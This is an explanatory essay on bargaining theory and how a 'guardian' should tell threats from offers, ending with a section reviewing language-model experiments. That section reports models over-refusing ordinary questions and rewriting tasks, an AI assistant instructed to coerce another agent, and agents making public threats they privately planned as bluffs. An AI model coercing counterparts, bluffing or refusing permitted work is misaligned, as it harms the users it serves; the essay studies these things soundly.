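*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) shows that all the major solutions in which threats can vary, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, give the same result for two players who can pay each other. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) extends Nash's idea to more players, and its solution also matches the coco value for two players.

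Kalai and Kalai derive the value from five conditions, one of which is that a player never loses by gaining another option. They argue that an arbiter should encourage players to reveal their options, because this helps to maximise the total. That is a good reason to reward a player for finding a better place to sell hot dogs, but not for having the option of killing a million people, which never adds to the best total. The condition covers both kinds of option, and together with the other four it leads to a price of 48.5 for the hostages.

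### A price that threats cannot raise

The guardian could try keeping Nash's even split with the no-payment baseline as the no-deal point. This gives a price of 54 in the land version and 0 in the hostage version, which seems to be just what the guardian needs.

The payment jumps once the rival stands to benefit from clearing the region. If clearing it would lose the rival 3 units, the rival gets nothing. If clearing it would gain the rival a tenth of a unit, the rival gets 50.05, because it would clear the region even with no payment on offer, and so the guardian's whole loss counts in its favour. A hostage taker could therefore get a large payment by finding a trivial use for the land, or by pretending to have found one.

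Alex Appel, who writes about bargaining between AI agents, proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value partly to avoid such jumps. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, an earlier post in the same series, explains that the problem with the coco value is that each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. Appel replaces that contest with a different one.

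Suppose one side commits to an action first, then pays the other side just enough to do what is best for the two of them together instead of what is best for itself. Whatever the first side has left is its extractable surplus. Under ROSE, each side gets half of the highest total the two can reach together, plus half the difference between its own extractable surplus and the other side's.

In the land version, the guardian would have to pay the rival 8 units to leave the land alone, so its extractable surplus is −8. The rival can get 8 by clearing the land. The best joint total is 0, so the rival should receive (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 units. In the hostage version, the rival does best for itself by leaving the people alone, and neither side can extract anything, so the price is 0. Threatening to kill them doesn't help the rival, because killing them would reduce the joint total and the guardian's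 payoff by the same 100 units, and the two reductions cancel out.

| How the price is set | Clearing costs the rival 3 (hostage version) | Clearing gains it 0.1 | Clearing gains it 8 (land version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split from the threatened outcome (Nash 1953, coco) | 48.5 | 50.05 | 54 |
| Even split from the no-payment baseline | 0 | 50.05 | 54 |
| ROSE | 0 | 0.1 | 8 |

Appel also proves that when one side can act and the other can only pay, as in the running example, ROSE is the only solution that meets five conditions. Neither side gets less than it could guarantee itself. The sides don't settle for one outcome when another would be better for both. Duplicate options make no difference. The side that can act never loses by gaining an option. An option that does nothing but destroy the other side's payoff has no effect on the price.

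The price can also be 8 if the rival's alternative is treated as a limit on the deal. The baseline is then that the people live and nobody pays, but the rival must get at least the 8 units it could get by clearing the land. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) treats groups of players similarly. Its formula subtracts each individual's no-deal payoff from what they get in the deal, but it uses what a group could get by itself only to limit the possible deals.

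ROSE can seem unfair to honest sellers. If a baker has already baked a loaf and would otherwise throw it away, he gets about a cent for it under ROSE, even if the ingredients cost him a dollar. He can avoid this by agreeing on the price before he bakes. His best alternative is then to keep his dollar, so the price has to be at least a dollar.

The same feature helps the guardian against the move-in rival, which spends 10 units to reach land worth 8. After it arrives, ROSE gives it 8 units, so it has lost 2 by coming. At Nash's price of 54, it would have gained 44. If it calls before it sets off, as the baker did, its best alternative is staying at home, and ROSE gives it nothing.

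One weakness of ROSE is that it relies heavily on knowing what the rival wants. If the rival exaggerates the value of the land by 10 units, the Nash price rises by 5 but the ROSE price rises by 10. A hostage taker that convinced the guardian it wanted the land for a power plant worth 30 units would collect 30.

ROSE also doesn't resist every threat, as Appel acknowledges. Harm that falls on the target whatever the target does has no effect on the ROSE value, but harm that depends on the target's choice does. Suppose the guardian can work on its own project, which is worth 30 units to it, or do a job for the rival that is worth 12 to the rival and nothing to the guardian. Without threats, both ROSE and coco leave the guardian with its 30 units. Now the rival builds a device, free to use, that turns the guardian's gain of 30 into a loss of 70 if the guardian works on its own project, and does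 nothing if it works for the rival. Coco then gives the rival 21 units, and ROSE gives it 6. The 6 would be the same if the device caused a loss of 700, because under ROSE the rival's reward depends on what it would gain if the guardian gave in. The rival still has some reason to build the device, but less reason to make it more harmful.

### When the sides disagree about the no-deal point

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a bargaining model of war to AIs with roughly human-level power. In this model, war gives each side some chance of winning everything but destroys resources, so some peaceful division is always better for both. Wars happen when the sides can't agree on their chances of winning or can't trust each other to keep a deal.

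Suppose people and an AI are competing for 100 units, each would lose 10 by fighting, and both think the AI has a 40% chance of winning. War is worth 30 to the AI and 50 to the people. Peace saves 20, and splitting that evenly gives the AI 40 and the people 60. But if the AI thinks its chance is 70%, it expects 60 from war while the people still expect 50. Together they would need at least 110 units to prefer peace, and there are only 100, so no deal is possible. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AIs, whose capabilities are hard to measure. Those capabilities may also grow quickly. If the AI's chance actually rose from 40% to 70% after a deal, it could demand 70 units, and people who foresaw this might not trust the original deal.

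Better measurement would settle a dispute about the chances of winning, but it wouldn't settle whether war should count as the no-deal point. Suppose everyone agrees that the AI has only a 5% chance of winning. War is then worth −5 to it and 85 to the people. An AI that could get nothing by threatening would stay at peace, so this is like the hostage version. Yet splitting the gains over war evenly still gives the AI 5 units for not starting a war it has no wish to fight.

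Bargaining theory can't resolve this, because it can compute a division only after somebody has decided which outcomes may count against whom. Nash's 1953 model derives the no-deal point from the players' own choices, but it assumes that every threat counts. ROSE assumes that a harm used only as pressure mostly shouldn't count. Both assumptions can be written as mathematical conditions, but neither follows from the mathematics.

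The price also doesn't depend only on whether the proposal is a threat. The rival that wants only the part of the region where 400,000 people live, but threatens to clear all of it, is making a threat. The guardian values those people's lives at 40 units. If that part is worth 8 units to the rival, an even split over it alone gives a price of (8 + 40) / 2 = 24 units. The guardian could object to the threat and still find 20 units a reasonable price for the rival to give up that part.

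In the land version, by contrast, both sides may agree that the proposal is an offer and still disagree about the price. The guardian could cite ROSE for a price of 8 units, and the rival could cite Nash for 54. If neither gives way, a million people die even though both sides wanted a deal. The rival asks for 20 units, which is between the two figures. A guardian that thinks this is too much can pay anyway, refuse, or accept only some of the time.

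## Deciding whether a refusal policy applies

The guardian should haggle over a price only if the proposal is an offer. If it is a threat, the guardian should apply its refusal policy, whatever the price. It can't always tell which it is facing, though, and the two possible mistakes have very different consequences.

### What each mistake costs

If the guardian refuses a rival that really wants the land, it loses 100 units instead of 20 and deters nobody. Giving in to a hostage-taker loses only 20 units, but it may encourage others. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to a $10,000 demand may therefore cost much more than $10,000.

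Suppose that the guardian can't tell the two versions apart at all. If it is known to give in, it attracts *k* hostage-takers for each genuine case, meaning each rival that really wants the land. It gives in to all of them, so it loses 20(1 + *k*) per genuine case. If it is known to refuse, hostage-takers stay away and it loses 100 per genuine case. The losses are equal when *k* is 4, which means that one demand in five is genuine. The guardian loses less by giving in to every demand if more than 20% are genuine, and by refusing every demand if fewer are.

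That 20% is a share of the demands that would arrive if the guardian were known to pay. A guardian with a reputation for refusing would hear from few hostage-takers, so nearly all the demands it received would be genuine. It might then conclude that paying was safe, but if it started paying, the hostage-takers would come back.

The break-even point also depends on facts the guardian may not know. If one deal in ten goes wrong and the people die anyway, paying loses an average of 30 lives per deal, and refusing loses fewer lives once *k* exceeds about 2.3. If some hostage-takers ignore the guardian's reputation, the case for paying is stronger. Suppose there is one such hostage-taker for every genuine case, and it kills its hostages when refused. Refusing everyone then loses 200 lives per genuine case, and paying everyone loses fewer until *k* reaches 9.

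### Paying only some of the time

Mikhail Samin's *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post about bargaining between agents that can predict each other, proposes a policy between always giving in and always refusing. Samin starts with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. A player who accepts anything will get tiny offers. Rejecting everything below $5 gives proposers a reason to be fair, but then both players get nothing whenever they honestly disagree about what is fair.

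Samin takes his solution from a story by Yudkowsky. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the other player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to offer an even split. The other player still gets $4 most of the time.

Samin applies the same rule to two drivers heading towards each other. A driver who keeps going while the other swerves gains 5, and each driver loses 100 in a crash. Samin treats a gain of 2 each as fair. If one driver has vowed not to swerve, the other should swerve 97% of the time. The first driver would then gain an average of 5 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03 = 1.85, which is less than the fair result.

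The guardian must pay far less often to deter the hostage-taker, whose threat becomes profitable once the chance of payment passes 3/23, or about 13%. The threshold is lower because the hostage-taker risks losing 3 to gain 20, while the reckless driver risks losing 100 to gain 5. If the hostage-taker would lose 150 units by killing the people, the guardian could pay up to 88% of the time without making the threat profitable. Paying some of the time therefore works best against threats that would badly hurt the threatener if carried out, which are also the least believable.

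If the guardian can't tell threats from genuine offers, it has to apply the 13% rate to both. It then pays 20 in three genuine cases out of 23 and loses 100 in the other twenty, an average loss of about 90, which is only 10 better than refusing everyone. If it could recognise genuine offers, it would lose only 20 on each, so telling the two apart is worth about 70 units per genuine case. The benefit is smaller if payment attracts few hostage-takers. With *k* at 2, the guardian loses 60 per genuine case by paying everyone, and recognising genuine offers reduces that loss by 40.

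Even giving in 13% of the time may be too often. Samin advises never giving in to a threatener whose payoffs are completely unknown, and otherwise giving in rarely enough to be safe. If the rival might lose anywhere from 1 to 5 units by killing the people, the safe rate is 1/21, or just under 5%.

The 13% rate also assumes that hostage-takers always carry out threats that the guardian refuses. The economist Reinhard Selten's 1976 model of kidnapping drops that assumption. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, explain that Selten's kidnapper never gains by killing the hostage, so the threat works only because he might do it irrationally. The probability that he does is *a* if the family offers nothing, and it falls to zero as the offer approaches the demand. If the police cannot catch him, his best demand is *a*/(1 + *a*) times what the hostage's life is worth to the family.

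For people worth 100 units, the demand comes to 20 units when *a* is 25%. The guardian would lose 25 units on average by refusing, so in a single encounter it does better to pay. But a hostage-taker that kills only a quarter of the time expects to lose 0.75 units when the guardian refuses, so the guardian would have to pay less than 4% of the time to make the threat unprofitable.

A rival can also ask again. If the guardian draws afresh for each message, with a 13% chance of giving in each time, it is about 50% likely to have given in by the fifth. It should therefore draw once for each danger, not once for each message. A commenter under Samin's post objects that people sometimes have good reasons to return with a better offer, such as new information. A rival that discovers the land is worth less than it thought might sincerely lower its demand, and a strict rule against second draws would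 miss that chance.

Another commenter asks how anyone could announce such a policy without being condemned for "gambling with lives". Samin suggests publishing a record of what one did in similar situations. A public draw would help the guardian more, because rivals could see that a payment resulted from the draw and not from the guardian giving in.

A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, objects that the rival has as much reason as the guardian to fix its policy and wait for the other to adapt. If the rival keeps making threats regardless, the guardian loses about 90 per hostage-taker at the 13% rate, almost as much as if it had always refused.

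### What a rough check is worth

The guardian can do much better with an imperfect check on the rival's motives. Suppose, as before, that 60% of rivals that want land have built over an empty region that nobody cared about, and that only 10% of hostage-takers have. If the guardian pays only rivals with such a record, a hostage-taker has a 10% chance of getting 20 units and a 90% chance of losing 3. It expects to lose 0.7 units, so it should stay away. The guardian still refuses 40% of the genuine cases, and it loses an average of 52 units across all genuine cases.

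| Policy | Average cost per genuine case |
|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 20(1 + *k*) |
| Refuse everyone | 100 |
| Pay 13% of demands at random | 90 |
| Pay only rivals that have used empty land | 52 |
| Pay only genuine rivals | 20 |

All the rows except the first assume that hostage-takers who expect to lose don't come. The check on empty land only narrowly deters them. If a hostage-taker lost 2 units instead of 3 by killing the people, it would expect to gain 0.2 and would make the threat.

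A weaker check can still help if the guardian combines it with a random draw. Suppose a check passes 90% of genuine rivals but also 30% of hostage-takers, which is too many. The guardian could pay a random 40% of those that pass. It would then pay hostage-takers 12% of the time, just below the limit, and genuine rivals 36%, so the average loss per genuine case would be about 71.

A hostage-taker that learned what the check looks for could build over some empty land first, so the guardian shouldn't announce exactly what it checks.

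### Who else is watching

So far, one guardian has faced many possible hostage-takers. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* that a refusal policy works best in this situation. Twenty hostage-takers could collect 400 units from a guardian that always paid. If the guardian refuses the first and loses 100 units, the other nineteen have reason to stay away. They also have no other targets they could intimidate by killing hostages.

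The advantage reverses when one extorter faces many targets. The extorter may even want one of them to resist, so that it can frighten the others. A rival that threatens twenty regions, each with its own guardian, could spend 3 units killing the people in one region and then collect 380 from the rest. The obvious region to make an example of is the one whose guardian has vowed never to pay, and that guardian loses 100 instead of the 20 it would have lost by paying.

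Refusing works again if all twenty guardians do it, since the rival would then spend 3 units per region and get nothing. But if even one of them pays after seeing a region destroyed, the rival comes out 17 units ahead. Each guardian would like to pay while the others refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares this problem to paying for a public good. Guardians avoid it if they verifiably follow a single rule, because the rival then effectively faces one target.

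When there are many extorters and many targets, Armstrong thinks several patterns of behaviour could be stable, and that a target might suffer for reasons unrelated to its own policy. When there is only one of each, neither has a reputation to protect, and the outcome depends on how credible they are to each other. The guardian should therefore find out who else the rival could threaten before it relies on its refusal policy.

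Armstrong contrasts extortion with brinksmanship, by which he means threatening to wreck a mutually beneficial deal to get better terms. He thinks brinksmanship usually backfires when there is an audience, because other people stop offering deals to somebody who wrecks them. This should reassure a guardian haggling over a genuine offer, but only if the rival needs willing partners. In the comments, Armstrong agrees that a buyer too dominant for suppliers to avoid is closer to an extorter. The guardian can't avoid a rival that controls the region, and such a rival might reject a fair price and clear the land to get better terms for the next region.

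### What kidnappings reveal

Armstrong remarks that refusing to negotiate with terrorists seems to have served governments pretty well, but the evidence is more mixed. In a review for the RAND Corporation, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) thinks there is better evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusing them deters it.

Brazil released 15 prisoners in 1969 to free the American ambassador, 40 the next year for the German ambassador, and then 70 for the Swiss ambassador. Argentina's government refused to make concessions, so guerrillas turned to company executives, whose employers paid. Ransom demands in Argentina rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. But Jenkins finds no noticeable decline in kidnappings of Americans after the United States adopted its policy of refusing concessions in 1973. Some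 kidnappers hadn't heard of the policy or didn't believe it. Others wanted publicity, which they could get without a ransom.

Researchers disagree about how much concessions encourage kidnapping. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimate that kidnappers' successes in negotiations led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) finds no clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens become hostages. It counted 225 American hostages since 2001 and 143 French ones, although France has often paid. Both findings can be right, since there may be more Americans to kidnap in dangerous places, and Brandt and colleagues ask how many more would have been kidnapped if the United States had paid.

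If the higher estimate applied to the guardian, giving in would attract fewer than one extra hostage-taker for each demand that would have come anyway. That is far below the break-even figure of 4, so giving in to every demand would be better than refusing. But the countries known for giving in made concessions in only about a quarter of their cases in those years, and giving in every time would probably attract more hostage-takers. Kidnappers also need people on the ground to seize each victim, whereas an AI may be able to threaten many regions at once. The figure for AIs could therefore be much higher, and nobody has data on it.

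Hostages do badly when their governments refuse. New America found that 81% of European Union hostages held by jihadist groups, excluding Britons, were freed, compared with 25% of Americans. Jenkins warns that the jihadists' hatred of the United States probably explains part of the gap.

### Capping the payment and punishing afterwards

The guardian can reduce the damage from its mistakes by paying less. It could cap its payment at what the rival proves it would give up by sparing the people, plus a little extra to make a deal worthwhile. In the land version, where the land is worth 8 units, the cap would be about 9. At that price, *k* would have to exceed 10 before refusing everyone became the better policy, and the guardian could pay hostage-takers up to 25% of the time without making their threats profitable.

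A cap alone doesn't deter hostage-takers. A rival that wants the land gives up 8 units to get 9, so it gains 1. A hostage-taker gives up nothing by letting the people live, so it gains all 9. If it can fake a use for the land by spending 5 units on surveys and machinery, it still gains 4. The cap makes hostage-taking less profitable, but the deterrence has to come from the demand for proof.

Jewish law has long had a similar cap. The Mishnah, a collection of legal teachings from around 200 CE, rules that captives should not be redeemed for more than their value. The Talmud, in the translation in Sefaria's *פדיון שבויים*, a set of texts on redeeming captives, asks whether this is meant to spare the community the expense or to avoid encouraging captors. It mentions Levi, son of Darga, who ransomed his daughter for 13,000 gold dinars. A rich father may pay whatever he likes if the rule protects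 only the community's money, but his payment does as much harm as anyone else's if the rule is meant to discourage captors.

If a captive's value means the price a slave buyer would pay, capping ransoms at that value gives captors no more than they would have earned anyway. Quicker sales might still encourage raids, as in Sudan.

The guardian could also pay hostage-takers and punish them later. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups has reduced kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. If the guardian could identify half of all hostage-takers, a penalty of more than 40 units would outweigh their expected gain of 20. It has to decide about payment while the people are in danger, but it can spend years investigating afterwards. A mistake would then mean fining an honest rival instead of letting a million people die, although honest rivals might become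 less willing to make deals.

The guardian's penalty for killing people should be much harsher than its penalty for taking the guardian's money. In Selten's model, the family recovers the ransom if the police catch the kidnapper, so better policing makes families willing to pay more and kidnappers demand more. Iqbal and colleagues avoid this side effect by raising only the chance of capture after a killing. They also show that if kidnappers are more likely to be caught after a release, killing the hostage may become the better choice. These penalties don't work against a rival too strong to punish.

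### The people the guardian refuses to save

A refusal policy can save the guardian resources and still be unfair to those who die because of it. If *k* is 5, refusing everyone costs the guardian 100 units per genuine case and paying everyone costs 120, so refusing saves 20. But everyone would have lived if the guardian had paid, both in the region the rival wanted and in the five where rivals had taken hostages. If only lives count, refusing is better only if the guardian needs those 20 units to protect people elsewhere, or if paying itself leads to deaths.

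Paying might well lead to deaths. *Should governments ever pay ransoms?* (World Economic Forum, 2014) estimates that militants had collected $125 million in ransoms over six years and used the money to arm themselves, and concludes that paying leads to more deaths than it prevents. Moen, a philosopher writing about a Danish family held by Somali pirates, grants that refusing does great human harm but thinks that paying does even more. Deals can also go wrong, and if one in ten does, paying everyone leads to more deaths than refusing everyone once *k* is above 9.

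These arguments are based on everybody's combined losses. Finkelstein (2016), in *Reason and Morals in Hostage Negotiations*, asks what people would choose for themselves before knowing whether they would be taken hostage. A policy of refusing to pay makes them less likely to be kidnapped but worse off if they are. The figures for kidnapped Westerners allow a crude comparison. If paying raises kidnappings by 87%, refusing cuts the risk of capture almost in half. But 75% of American hostages of jihadist groups did not go free, about four times the share of European Union hostages (19%), so somebody who cared only about getting home would choose a government that pays.

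That comparison exaggerates the case for paying, since it attributes all of the Americans' worse treatment to their government's policy. It also leaves out the local people killed with the help of ransom money, who were never likely to be ransomed themselves. Finkelstein adds that governments might deter kidnappers just as well by punishing them more severely, in which case a ban on negotiating would take away the hostages' best hope for little benefit.

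The people in the land version have a stronger complaint than hostages do. A hostage whom the guardian refuses to ransom has at least benefited from the policy, because it made capture less likely. People who live on land that a rival wants for its own use get no such protection, since the rival will come whatever the guardian's reputation. They die so that people in other regions will be safer from hostage-takers. They might have agreed to this if nobody knew which regions rivals would want, but not if they were known to live on the best site for a power plant. The guardian therefore owes them a serious effort to find out what the rival wants before refusing.

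The philosopher Jeffrey Howard argues in *Kidnapped* that a state's duty to protect its citizens from murder gives it a duty to pay ransoms unless something outweighs it. He doesn't think the risk of future kidnappings does. He thinks a better objection is that a state that pays becomes complicit in the injustices its money funds. He concludes that paying is wrong unless the state can make up for its contribution to them.

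Howard's objection applies even to a genuine offer. The guardian should refuse if the rival would use the 20 units to clear another region whose people the guardian values at more than 80. The guardian may be able to avoid this problem by paying with something useless for clearing land, much as West Germany paid for prisoners in goods.

A refusal policy can't protect people kidnapped before anyone knew about it. New America reports that France began trying to pay fewer ransoms in 2010, and that 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths in its records came after a failed rescue that year. The guardian could announce that it will refuse all future threats but pay for people already held. That would be fairer to those hostages, but hostage-takers might reasonably expect another exception next time.

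## Whether language models can tell threats from offers

Under a refusal policy, someone or something must judge which proposals are threats. If the guardian resembled today's AI agents, a language model would make that judgement. Language models, which learn to write by predicting text, power both chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and agents that bargain for people.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model can tell the land version from the hostage version. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a forthcoming study that may do so, *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers* by Karbing, Torr and Hammond. For now, the evidence comes from experiments on related abilities.

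### Giving threats a harmless target

The most detailed experiments are by Oesterheld and colleagues, who tested surrogate goals as a way to make threats less harmful. A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an AI agent so that threats will target it instead of anything the owner values. If Alice threatens Bob's business with $100 of hostile advertisements, for example, Bob could make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. She could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refused and she carried out the threat, she would lose $100 and Bob's business would be unharmed.

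This works only if the agent gives in to both threats equally often and Alice believes that it will. If burning money worked less well, she would go back to the advertisements. Even if it worked equally well, she would have no reason to switch, so Bob might make his agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat.

The guardian could adopt a surrogate goal too, by caring as much about the rival burning 3 units of its own energy as about a million people dying. A hostage-taker could then threaten to burn the energy instead of killing the people, who would live even if the guardian refused. A rival in the land version would have no reason to accept the substitute, because it gains 8 units by clearing the land. A rival that insisted on threatening the people would therefore look like one that wanted the land. But if the guardian started giving in to such rivals more readily, hostage-takers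 would also insist on threatening the people.

To test surrogate goals, the researchers had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, which they corrected by hand. Each has a normal threat, a substitute threat and a pointless threat, all costing the threatener the same amount. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The normal threat is to spread damaging rumours about him, and the substitute is to burn the money that spreading them would cost. A pointless threat is to spend the money on something that matters to nobody, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

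The researchers asked each model what the target should do, sampling 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often it gave in. The aim was for a model with the surrogate goal to give in to the substitute threat as often as it had originally given in to the normal one. They compared several methods:

- **Plain prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and ask the model to adopt one.
- **Three steps.** The model first detects whether anybody is threatening to burn their own money. If so, it rewrites the scenario with the corresponding normal threat. It then decides how to respond to the rewritten scenario.
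- **Fine-tuning.** The model gets extra training on examples of the desired responses.

Each of the three steps happens in a separate conversation, so the model that makes the decision never sees the substitute threat. If it did, it might reason that burnt money doesn't harm the user and refuse more often.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method came a close second, and plain prompting did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, so a surrogate goal should not have affected the models' choices. The three-step method changed those choices by roughly 1% to 5%, fine-tuning by about 9%, and plain prompting by a little over 5% if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10% if it didn't. Plain prompting also made Claude 3 Opus much worse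 at standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions.

Refusals also affected the three-step method. GPT-3.5 declined to rewrite the threats so often that the researchers got usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

### Giving in to pointless threats

Before settling on their final instructions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to normal ones. A guardian with this weakness might hand over 20 units to stop a rival from baking bread. It would fail at the first step of classifying a proposal, which is to check whether refusing leads to anything the recipient dislikes.

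The researchers suggest that the models had rarely seen a pointless threat in their training text. If a character in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves otherwise, the other character probably has some reason to dread the loaves. If this explanation is right, the models inferred that the threatened act must matter because someone had threatened it, which is reasonable when reading a story but does a poor job of protecting a user.

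The researchers then told the models never to give in to harmless or unbelievable threats, and gave examples, because they couldn't tell whether a surrogate goal was working in a model that gave in to everything. The early finding therefore describes models without such guidance, and the paper gives no rates for it. The models are also old versions, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dating from November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from 2024. Newer models may do better, but that needs testing.

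### Why none of the scenarios has a disputed baseline

In these experiments, a threat must involve a harmful act that the threatener would "otherwise not be interested in", so every scenario resembles the hostage version. In one, an airline says it will cancel its flights between Miami and Fairbanks unless the airport cuts its landing fees by $30,000. Cancelling would cost the airline $100,000, so it would presumably keep flying if it knew the airport would never give in. If the route were losing money, the same message would be an offer to keep it open in exchange for lower landing fees.

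Some scenarios leave the cost of carrying out the threat vague, which brings them closer to the guardian's problem. The researchers labelled these scenarios, but to test whether fine-tuning carried over to unfamiliar cases, they split the scenarios by whether the threatened act was immoral.

The instructions don't tell the models to consider the baseline either. They tell the models to give in when refusing would lead to overwhelming losses and the threat is believable enough. The examples include a kidnapper and an employee who will join a competitor unless she gets a raise. But the employee may have found a better job that she would take anyway without the raise, which makes her proposal an offer by the no-payment baseline. A guardian that followed these instructions would probably pay in both versions, since its own losses are the same in each. This isn't an objection to the experiments,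 which were meant to test whether a model responds consistently, not whether it responds wisely.

The researchers used a separate instruction to remove threats from scenarios that weren't supposed to contain any. It defines a threat as promising to do something harmful if demands aren't met, and both the land and hostage versions fit that definition.

### How a classifier defines a threat

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (October 2026) defines a threat more narrowly, requiring that the sender be the one who would impose the harm. Two agents, one for self-driving cars and one for human drivers, bargain over shares of a road for up to five rounds, and a language model then labels each message.

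Stating the fallback doesn't usually count as a threat, because the agent doesn't control it. If the agents don't agree, the rules divide the road in proportion to each side's traffic, whatever the agents last demanded. An agent that mentions this is like the person in Anderson's example who reports somebody else's plan to beat M up.

The fallback would also make a good baseline, but the classifier doesn't use it. If one side vows to raise its claim unless the other gives way, the classifier counts that as a threat. But raising a claim can't push the other side below its fallback share, which depends only on traffic, so measured against the fallback the message is just hard bargaining. A guardian that relied on the classifier to decide what to refuse would therefore turn down many ordinary deals.

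The study also had each agent write a private note about its plans every turn. The classifier found a threat in the private note in only 16 of 4,958 turns. Public threats were far more common, and in about 160 of these cases the agent planned in its note to make the other side concede but not to punish it for refusing. Some of these threats may have been bluffs. But the evidence is weak because one small model, Gemma 3 12B, did both the bargaining and the labelling, and labels for rare categories are uncertain, according to the paper.

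### How models respond to coercion

More recent models have faced open threats. In one test by Smith and colleagues, two AI assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. The researchers told one assistant to coerce the other and gave it ways to impose penalties. It got its preferred time in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when it negotiated fairly. But 44.7% of the coercive runs ended with no meeting, which was worse for both users. Coercion improved the average result in nine of the 18 pairings of models and worsened it in seven.

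The breakdowns don't show that the targets recognised the proposals as threats or refused them on principle. When the researchers told the assistant to use only persuasion, 34.9% of runs also ended without a meeting, most often because the assistant turned down a compromise that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had proposed. The coercion runs also had at most eight turns instead of 12, which left less time to agree.

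There is better evidence that models notice obvious threats. In other tests, the target reviewed the sender's work and named the coercion in 80% of the rejections that followed a threat. The researchers had told the sender to coerce, so the baseline was clear. It is also clear in *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025), in which a scripted agent takes 25 units of a shared resource every month and threatens to use up the rest if anybody objects.

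Models may also respond to how a prompt describes people's rights. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, ran eight leading models through a simulated dispute within NATO over Greenland. In the English-language runs, the models escalated much less when prompts stressed Greenland's right to self-determination and the rules of international law that no state may set aside. This suggests mentioning rights could move a model towards the moral baseline, although the simulation measured escalation, not how the models classified proposals.

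### Testing the baseline directly

A direct test would give a model the same message from the rival twice, with different background facts. Clearing the region would gain the rival 8 units in one case and lose it 3 in the other. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of 17 models bargaining for their users, instead changes the other side's language in some comparisons and keeps its concessions the same. Urgent wording and appeals to authority had almost no effect on how often the agents committed breaches, but this doesn't show whether they would notice a change in the facts.

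The land and hostage versions alone can't show which baseline a model is using, because it would give the same two answers with either the expected baseline or the no-payment baseline. Two cases from earlier would distinguish these baselines. In one, a rival with no use for land kills people every month to make its demands believable. In the other, a rival that sends free medicine because this helps its own research says it will stop unless the guardian pays.

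| Case | Expected baseline | Moral baseline | No-payment baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land version | Offer | Threat | Offer |
| Hostage version | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Monthly killings | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| Free medicine | Threat | Offer | Threat |

Each baseline gives a different set of answers to the four cases. A model that called every case a threat would fully match none of the baselines, but it would agree with the no-payment baseline on three of the four cases, so a test needs plenty of genuine offers.

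The test should ask separately what the rival would do if it were certain nobody would ever pay, whether the proposal is a threat, and whether to pay. A model might answer the first question correctly and then ignore its answer. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* found something similar in ordinary bargaining, where models worked out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably get better deals as a result. Asking the questions in separate conversations, as in the three-step method, would show what a model decides when nobody has prompted it to think about the baseline.

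The useful score for the last question is how much more often a model pays in the land version than in the hostage version. A model that always pays scores zero, and so does one that always refuses. With only 20 samples of each version, a model with a true payment rate of 50% in both would typically show a difference of about 16 percentage points by chance. Averaging over 100 pairs of scenarios would reduce that error to about 1.6 points.

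The scenarios would also need to vary in tone, so that a model couldn't succeed by treating rude messages as threats. Oesterheld and colleagues built calm, aggressive, subtle and obvious versions of their threats but left them out of their reported results. A polite hostage-taker and an aggressive developer would make a good pair. Some pairs should be about rents, noise or flight routes instead of killing, because we can't test a model's judgement if it refuses to discuss mass death.

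The test would be much easier than the guardian's real problem if it stated the rival's payoffs. In a harder version, the model would see only evidence, such as land surveys, equipment orders and what the rival did with empty regions, and some of it would be fake. The model could also choose which records to request. A model that asked only how many people would die would miss the evidence that distinguishes a threat from an offer.
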